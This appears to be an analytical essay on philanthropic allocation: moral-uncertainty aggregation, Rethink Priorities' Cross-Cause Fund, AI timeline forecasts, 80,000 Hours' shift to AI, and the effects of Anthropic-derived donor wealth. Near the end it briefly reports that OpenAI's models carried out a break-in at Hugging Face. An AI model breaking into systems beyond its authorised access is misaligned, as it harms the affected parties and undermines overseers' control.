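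Splitting by credence gives 60% to the catastrophic-risk fund and 40% to the health fund. This requires no exchange rate between the views, but it ignores how much the choice matters under each one. If people who held view B scored the catastrophic-risk fund 9 and the health fund 10, they would care little which fund got the money, but the rule would still reserve 40% for health.

Bargaining is meant to do better. Imagine a moral parliament with sixty delegates for view A and forty for view B. If they can't agree, each side spends its own share on its favourite fund. That fallback scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4 for A's delegates and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B's. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. The version used here gives the larger side's gain more weight in the product.

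With only these two funds, the two sides can't make a deal, because moving a dollar either way helps one and hurts the other. Adding a pandemic-preparedness fund that scores 70 on view A and 7 on view B makes a deal possible, since spending everything on it would beat the fallback for both sides. Nash's rule gives about 87% of the budget to this fund, though it is neither side's first choice, and the rest to the catastrophic-risk fund. This split scores about 74 for A's delegates and 6.1 for B's.

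| Rule | Split between the original two funds | Split with the pandemic fund available | What the donor must supply besides credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected score | 100% catastrophic risk | 100% catastrophic risk | An exchange rate between the views |
| Split by credence | 60% catastrophic risk, 40% health | 60% catastrophic risk, 40% health | Each view's favourite fund |
| Nash bargaining | 60% catastrophic risk, 40% health | 87% pandemic, 13% catastrophic risk | The size of gains within each view, and a fallback |

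Nash bargaining needs no exchange rate either. Multiplying all of A's scores by 1,000 raises the product for every deal by the same factor, so the best deal stays the same. But the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If they would then hold a majority vote, A's sixty delegates could take the whole budget for their favourite fund and would have no reason to bargain.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund works

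In May 2026, three years after its earlier cross-cause model, Rethink Priorities turned these ideas into the Cross-Cause Fund, which anyone can give to. The fund passes donations on to eight others: three for animals, two for global health, and one each for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (2026) estimates that only 2% of effective altruism's research on priorities in 2025 compared options across causes.

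Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out a four-step process that starts by estimating what each fund achieves in its own units, such as years of human life saved or chicken suffering averted. Staff run thousands to millions of simulations per fund to produce a range of results. The inputs are often rough, even when the outcomes can be counted. For campaigns against cages, Rethink Priorities combined an outside evaluator's range of 2 to 44 hens per dollar with one charity's own figure of 2. Staff multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15, because campaigns also speed up reforms, then cut the result by 70%, because the next dollar probably achieves less than past ones did. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

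Next, staff define the worldviews (14 at launch) and give each one a credence. The worldviews differ in how they weigh a year of life against a doubling of income or a year of a shrimp's suffering, and in how they treat risk and the distant future. The model separates the chance that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A cautious donor may treat a 50% chance that a chicken feels pain differently from certainty that it feels half as much as a person, because helping the chicken is a gamble only in the first case.

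The third step turns each fund's range of results into one score per worldview. Staff split the future into six periods, from the first five years to everything after year 500, and give each period two factors between 0 and 1. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade or a future that is smaller than expected. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that nobody can tell whether the effects are good or bad. A cluelessness factor of 0 leaves the period out, much as bracketing does.

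Attitudes to risk also affect the split. Risk-averse worldviews penalise a fund that might achieve nothing or do harm, and some also give less weight to extreme successes. One risk profile counts results in full up to the 97.5th percentile and gives steadily less weight to those above it. Suppose a catastrophic-risk fund does 1,000 units of good in 2% of simulations and nothing in the rest, for an expected value of 20. If the profile cuts the top results to a tenth of their value, the fund scores 2, less than a health fund that reliably does 5 units. If the same expected value came from a 4% chance of 500 units, some of the successes would fall below the cut-off and count in full, so the fund would score 8.75 and still beat the health fund. Rethink Priorities admits that the 2.5% threshold is a judgement call.

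Finally, the model combines the scores to divide an assumed budget of $200 million. It allocates $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's cost-effectiveness as that fund receives money. It repeats this under six aggregation methods (nine at launch), including Nash bargaining and maximising expected score, then averages the six results, weighted by the team's confidence in each method. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours the bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

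### The split and the first round

Animal welfare gets the largest share. One reader of the launch announcement put it at 46%, and another described it as 2.5 times the share for human welfare. Those figures imply about 18% for global health and 36% for catastrophic risks, with most of the catastrophic-risk money going to AI. Rethink Priorities says that animal campaigns help very large numbers of animals cheaply, and that their effects are easier to observe than those of catastrophic-risk work. It also says that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible.

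Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. That is about a third of a single $2 million step in the model. A donor of that size would hardly run into diminishing returns, so the case for spreading the money widely depends on treating each gift as part of a much larger pool. Rethink Priorities does this, describing its donors as contributing to a "megadonor". This makes sense if other donors' money would otherwise go to the wrong places in roughly the same proportions. A donor who thinks large funders neglect one of these areas might do better to give only to that area.

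### Which inputs decide the catastrophic-risk share?

The weight given to the distant future probably matters most. Suppose a catastrophic-risk fund does 5 units of good in its first century and 10,000 after year 500, while a health fund does 20, all of them soon. If a worldview multiplies the good done after year 500 by 0, the health fund wins by 20 to 5. If it multiplies that good by 0.01, the health fund loses by 20 to 105. Rethink Priorities confirmed to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero gives catastrophic-risk funds very large scores, other things being equal. It limits the effect by including five worldviews, with a combined 30% of the credence, that ignore everything after the first hundred years. This works under bargaining, where those worldviews keep some control of the money, but not when the model maximises the expected score.

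The estimates for catastrophic-risk funds base the size of the distant future on another assumption, the "time of perils," in which risk is high now and much lower later. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities called this a weakness, since risk might stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly. She chose it because it makes the calculation manageable and because people who work on these risks would consider it fair. The second reason is generous to a field that is competing with others for money. Any error in the assumption would carry over into the results for a worldview that counts the distant future in full.

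The split also depends heavily on estimates of how much risk comes from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and of how much any project can reduce that risk. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* therefore warns donors that the division among these three areas is less certain than the rest of the split.

At launch, the model cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, in case AI causes a catastrophe or makes that work pointless. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, settled on the figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. The figure sounds arbitrary, but it matters less than one might expect. Davis reported that raising the cut to 90% gave AI only a little more money and catastrophic risks as a whole less, because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Under a risk-averse worldview, long shots remain unattractive even when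 the alternatives lose value.

Rethink Priorities is still preparing the full analysis it promised of how the split responds to each input. Until then, donors can experiment with Donor Compass, its online tool, which asks four questions and runs the answers through a version of the model. An advanced mode exposes all the inputs. One user found the result hard to trust because the tool didn't explain how the answers had led to it. The user understood what 0% and 100% meant on the slider for prioritising AI, but not 20%.

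Vasco Grilo objected that the quiz leaves out many reasonable views about animals. Apart from "only humans matter", the lowest option gives a shrimp 0.1% of a person's weight, while weighting by neuron count would give it about a thousandth of that. He also asked why the model covers effects after year 500 but not effects on soil insects, which might outweigh the benefit to hens. Duffy answered that researchers have established ways to model extinction and broadly agree that it would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether farming reforms help or harm soil insects. Another commenter, Nick Laing, would leave both kinds of effect out of the model.

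Laing worried mainly about the makeup of the team. He had an AI model rank the researchers' past interests and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that those researchers weren't the main contributors, that the project's leader had started her career in global health, and that he himself had founded a global health charity. He doubted that any effective altruism organisation was unbiased on the question, said his team published its assumptions for that reason, and asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong.

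Davis is right that a list of backgrounds is poor evidence of bias, and publishing the inputs is much better than what most funders do. But Laing has a point that a model with perhaps hundreds of judgement calls can lean one way without any of them being clearly mistaken. A better test would be to have several groups with different leanings choose the inputs independently, then compare the splits. If the share for catastrophic risks ranged from 10% to 70%, donors would learn more from that range than from the single figure of 36%.

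### Who chooses the values?

A more basic objection is that the same small circle chooses which moral views to consider. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will produce better beings than present humans with the beliefs that we should maximise total wellbeing and that the far future should often determine what we do now. They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, a fair and sustainable civilisation that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably find it strange to group that with extinction.

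Their evidence that these values are unusual is mixed. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those would want to maximise total wellbeing. Their figures on transhumanists come from a 2007 survey of one association, which is weak evidence about today's funders. Their evidence about where the influence lies is stronger. The main research centres are in or around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and billionaires and millionaires fund a disproportionate share of the work.

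Cremer and Kemp also object to expected-value methods, which they consider hard to justify under this much uncertainty and inconsistent with the methods used to study disasters and climate. They worry about "response risk", the danger that a policy meant to prevent catastrophe does net harm.

They propose studying how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. They want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow better methods from neighbouring fields, and bring in people with different views. They also want the public to have a say in judging policies, through deliberation as well as surveys.

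Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that scholars only explore ideas and don't make decisions. They answer that the field is deliberately gaining influence, and cite a vision-setting report by the UN Secretary-General and a think tank that passes its advice to the British government. Their answer is convincing, and it applies even more to funders.

Another reply is that preventing extinction doesn't require unusual values. Shulman and Thornley make a cost-benefit case for spending billions that counts only people alive today. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, but they dispute that those theories support putting the far future first. So this reply works for pandemics and AI safety, but not for projects whose value depends on trillions of future lives.

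It is also unclear whom a vote would represent. Future people and animals can't take part, and some of the lawyers Bliss studied feared that living people would ignore unlikely disasters. Deliberation might reduce that neglect, because participants hear the evidence before they decide. The case for requiring public consent also seems stronger for some grants than for others. A donor who stockpiles respirators imposes little on anyone, while one who lobbies for new surveillance powers affects people who never agreed to them.

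Dividing money between worldviews partly answers the objection, because no single set of values controls the budget. But staff at Coefficient and Rethink Priorities still choose the worldviews and decide how much weight each gets. Rethink Priorities' model represents duty-based ethics only through rough numerical stand-ins and leaves out virtue ethics. One commenter couldn't find his preferred moral theory in it.

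A funder could go further and let a randomly chosen panel of citizens set the credences. That would be cheap, but it might not change the allocation if staff still chose the aggregation method. If the panel cut the credence in view A from 60% to 20%, splitting by credence would give 80% of the money to the health fund. Maximising the expected score would still give all of it to the catastrophic-risk fund, which would score 20 points to the health fund's 8.2.

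## How do deadlines and new money change the choice?

Even a funder who has settled exactly how much weight each moral view deserves could back a project that finishes too late to matter. A plan to make AI safer is worth only what it can deliver before a dangerous system arrives. What other donors do in the meantime also changes what the next dollar can buy.

### Lead times

Suppose a donor can fund either a two-year plan with a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe or an eight-year plan with a 5% chance. Neither plan helps if the catastrophe comes before the plan is finished, so the donor should multiply each plan's chance of success by the chance that it will be finished in time.

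| Chance that the event comes after year 2 and after year 8 | Two-year plan | Eight-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% (distant deadline) | 0.95% | **3%** |
| 70% and 10% (near deadline) | **0.7%** | 0.5% |
| Even odds between the two forecasts | 0.83% | **1.75%** |

Given enough time, the eight-year plan is five times as likely to succeed as the two-year plan. It is therefore the better choice whenever an event that hasn't happened by year two has more than a 1-in-5 chance of not happening in the next six years. That chance is 63% with the distant deadline and 14% with the near one.

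Dropping slow projects can be a mistake even when a near deadline is plausible. In the last row, the donor would have to be more than 91% confident in the near deadline for the fast plan to come out ahead. That threshold depends on the slow plan being so much better. If the slow plan's chance of success were 2% instead of 5%, the fast plan would come out ahead at 50% confidence.

Only some risks have a deadline. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) follows Bostrom in calling a continuing danger like nuclear war a state risk, and a one-time danger like the first superintelligent AI a step risk. If nuclear war is equally likely in each of the next fifty years, a plan that takes eight years to complete misses 16% of the danger but still protects against the rest. A plan for superintelligent AI is useless if it is ready a month after the AI arrives. Nuclear and pandemic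 projects may face the same deadline, because such an AI could kill everyone or remove most other dangers.

People may also be able to postpone the deadline. McAleese guessed that each extra year of research would lower the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point, while a year's delay would add only 0.0001 points of natural risk, such as from asteroids. On those figures, delay is worthwhile unless other dangers, including engineered pandemics, add more than about a point a year. Delay also helps every unfinished project. Under the table's near deadline, raising the chance that the event comes after year eight from 10% to 20% would double the value of every eight-year plan.

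### How long is there?

People argue most about when AI will match the best human AI researchers, because AI could then speed up its own development.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

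Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason is a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

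Other forecasts are more spread out. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1-in-3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years at 10% to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at over 50%.

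Sceptics also make economic arguments. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises several, including Ramez Naam's point that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than a gap between 2027 and 2040 makes it seem. A funder who accepts Erdil's numbers should still take seriously a 1-in-10 or 1-in-5 chance of having three years or less, and under Kokotajlo's there may be a large chance, though less than half, of having more time.

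Forecast dates also change faster than projects do. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. By the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the forecasts for 2027 came in November. These forecasts concern different milestones, so the size of the swing is hard to state exactly. Still, a funder who approved a seven-year programme in January because of the 2034 date would have had trouble defending it by December. *Quickly, There's No Time* seems right to advise against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

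### Which work fits which deadline?

A near deadline reduces the value of student outreach the most. Suppose $1 million could either fund outreach today that produces five extra researchers who start useful work in 2031, or pay five experienced people for one year now. If the crucial event comes in 2028, outreach will have contributed nothing and the experienced people will have contributed five years of work. If it comes in 2040, the recruits will have contributed 45 years, though their salaries cost extra. Counting only years of work, outreach is better if the chance of the later date is above 1 in 9. But a year of work in 2027 may well be worth more than one in 2035 if the field has few people and little time, which could easily reverse the result.

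Basic research has a similar problem, because after someone makes a discovery, someone else has to build it into a real system. McAleese argued that experiments on current methods are more valuable when the deadline is near, since the first dangerous systems will probably use those methods. If the deadline is distant, the methods may change, so theory that doesn't depend on a particular design looks better.

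Legislation often takes effect later than its signing date suggests. Illinois's audits, for example, don't start until 2028. For a 2027 deadline, campaigners would do better to ask for something that governments or companies can do immediately. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

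People inside the AI companies can act fastest, because they can change how a model is trained or guarded this month. Working there is therefore the natural choice for anyone who expects the event in 2027. But 80,000 Hours warns that a person working at an AI company can also do a lot of accidental harm, and someone who expects the event in 2040 has more reason to worry about speeding up AI development.

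Some work makes sense on most forecasts. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause and Kokotajlo disagrees, but Patel reports that both think antagonising China is a mistake if a global treaty may be needed. Groundwork for such a treaty would help a pause in 2027 and would still be useful in 2035.

### 80,000 Hours bets on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while continuing to cover many others. In April 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: artificial general intelligence could arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, there is a chance to influence it before laws and norms are set, and the organization was well placed to help people use that chance.

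80,000 Hours has almost completely stopped researching careers in areas unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online, and its job board still lists other roles, but with a higher standard for including them. Work on pandemics remains in scope where AI affects the risk. 80,000 Hours says that it is "taking a bet" and that the neglected areas will become more neglected.

The most common objection accepts that AI is urgent but disputes the method. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum would have preferred a separate AI organisation. The reader argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted site that could help people who weren't ready to work on AI, and that newer groups couldn't quickly replace it. The reader added that if AI really is five years away, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity experts to do their best work now. A staff member replied that a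 second website wouldn't settle what to do with the existing one, which didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

Both sides have a point, but the reply is weaker on who would fill the gap. 80,000 Hours said there was room for someone to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, but a new service would take a few years to build an audience, and a near deadline doesn't leave that much time.

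Another commenter, untanglerfish, wanted 80,000 Hours to promise to return to many causes if its expectations failed, for example if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement said staff would identify warning signs, but it didn't give any figures. It originally referred to AGI "by 2030", but after January 2026 the page read "within the next decade", with a note that 2030 to 2035 now seemed more likely than before 2030. 80,000 Hours kept the same strategy. That may have been reasonable, since ten years is still short compared with a career, and forecasts have since moved earlier again. But without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether any delay would have been long enough to change the decision.

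### Give now or later?

The traditional argument for waiting is that money grows and donors learn. At a 7% return, $1 million becomes $1.4 million in five years, and by then the donor should know more about which projects work. McAleese gives a reason to expect this in AI safety: as the date gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system.

But suppose spending on the cause grows fivefold over those five years. With logarithmic returns, each dollar then does a fifth as much good, so the $1.4 million achieves only 28% of what $1 million would achieve today. If there is also a 40% chance that the event comes first, the figure falls to 17%. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the donor learned enough to choose grants six times as good.

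Fields of research can also grow faster than investments. If each researcher trains one more every four years, ten extra researchers become 40 after eight years, while money invested at 7% a year grows by only 72%. A donor can't instead wait and pay for all 40 in the final year, because there would be nobody to train them. So waiting makes the most sense for grants that buy a finished product, such as a stockpile of masks, and the least for grants that build teams.

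Shares in AI companies complicate this. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, and it listed on the stock market later that year at $1.5 trillion. An early investor who held on for those months had roughly four times as much to give, which would make up for a fourfold fall in the value of each dollar. Such shares do best when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent, so holding them is a sensible hedge if the owner can sell before the deadline. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If the AI Futures Project is right, that leaves them little time to donate before the deadline.

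Even donors who want to give quickly can find it difficult. Forbes India reported that Tuna and Moskovitz hoped to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they could, but that it kept growing. They donated over $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had around $21 billion left. That is roughly 3% a year, which almost any ordinary investment return would exceed.

Their giving has since sped up. In November 2026 Coefficient and their foundation added $3.5 billion to what they had promised GiveWell's recommended programmes, for a total of $4.5 billion over three years. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that much more money is coming, so it is better to save lives now while doing so is cheaper, and that charities need time to grow. Global health has no deadline like AI's, and the argument for speed still works there.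 Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, reasoned the same way about his own donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports his view that if large donors are about to arrive, a small donor's dollars are worth more beforehand. (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, and Kaufman has donated to its publisher.)

### What large new donors do to the ranking

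Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put another 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, about four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list. Nobody knows how much will go to existential risk, because groups working on global health, animal welfare and many other causes also hope for a share.

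Suppose 5% of the $40 billion, or $2 billion a year, goes to AI safety, which now gets a little over $1 billion. That would roughly triple AI safety funding and cut the value of the next dollar to about a third. A donor who had considered AI safety twice as good as nuclear security should then switch to nuclear security, because AI safety would be only two-thirds as good. The ranking can therefore reverse even if nobody learns anything new about either risk.

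This calculation assumes that the new donors fund the same mixture of work as the old ones, but they may not. People whose wealth is in AI shares might be more willing to fund technical research than a campaign to halt AI development. If so, a donor without such shares would do better to look for gaps in AI safety funding than to leave the field.

The new money will also be hard to spend well. Coefficient Giving, already short of grantmakers, set out in the spring to hire at least ten people for its catastrophic-risk teams, one of which handles special projects for short timelines. If each hire moves $10 million to $50 million a year, ten can handle $100 million to $500 million, at most a quarter of the extra $2 billion. Funders could make each grant larger, but that favours organisations that are already big. A new grantmaker with good judgement may now add more than a donor who gives a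 few million dollars.

Relying on one funder is risky even if its staff are excellent. If a single funder provides nearly all the money and has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a good line of work, that work has a 20% chance of getting nothing. With three funders who make their mistakes independently, the chance is 0.8%. If the three hire from the same small circle, the chance is somewhere in between, probably closer to 20%. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth, and it would be healthy if he is right.

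New donors may not fix this problem if their money all depends on the same thing. Redwood Research, one of the organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so they wouldn't profit personally, but a fall in the share price would still reduce the money available for grants. If the price halved, the founders' pledge would fall to $56 billion, even though the danger from AI might be no smaller. Organisations that check on AI companies have a strong reason to keep a year or two of reserves and to find some donors whose money comes from outside AI.

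### When should a funder leave a cause?

The basic test for leaving a cause is whether the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, after accounting for what would be lost by switching. This can happen because others now fund the cause well, because an essential step in its theory of change no longer holds, or because none of its remaining projects can finish in time. A long period without visible success isn't enough reason by itself, since success against existential risk would usually be invisible too.

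When a funder changes causes, its staff lose contacts and expertise, and its old grantees need final grants. Suppose a funder does 100 units of good a year in its current cause and could do 120 in another, but would lose 60 units by moving. It would take three years to make up the loss, so the funder should stay put if the deadline is sooner than that. If the other cause offers 500 units a year, the funder makes up the loss in about two months, and a near deadline is a reason to hurry. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for moves with large gains and weaken it for moves with small ones.

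New donors also create a coordination problem. If $2 billion is about to reach AI safety, each existing funder has a reason to leave for something more neglected, but if they all leave, the field loses the people best able to advise the new donors. 80,000 Hours said it announced its change publicly partly so that others could adjust their plans. Funders could also announce their plans before they move, and could leave in stages as they see whether the promised money arrives.

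A funder can best avoid leaving a programme too late, or too often, by choosing the trigger beforehand. It might decide to close its student programme if its median forecast puts the crucial event within three years at two annual reviews in a row. Requiring two reviews would have prevented it from closing and reopening the programme as forecasts swung during 2026. But waiting for the second review would waste a year if the earlier date turned out to be right, so a funder who thinks the event could plausibly happen in 2027 should review its plans every few months.
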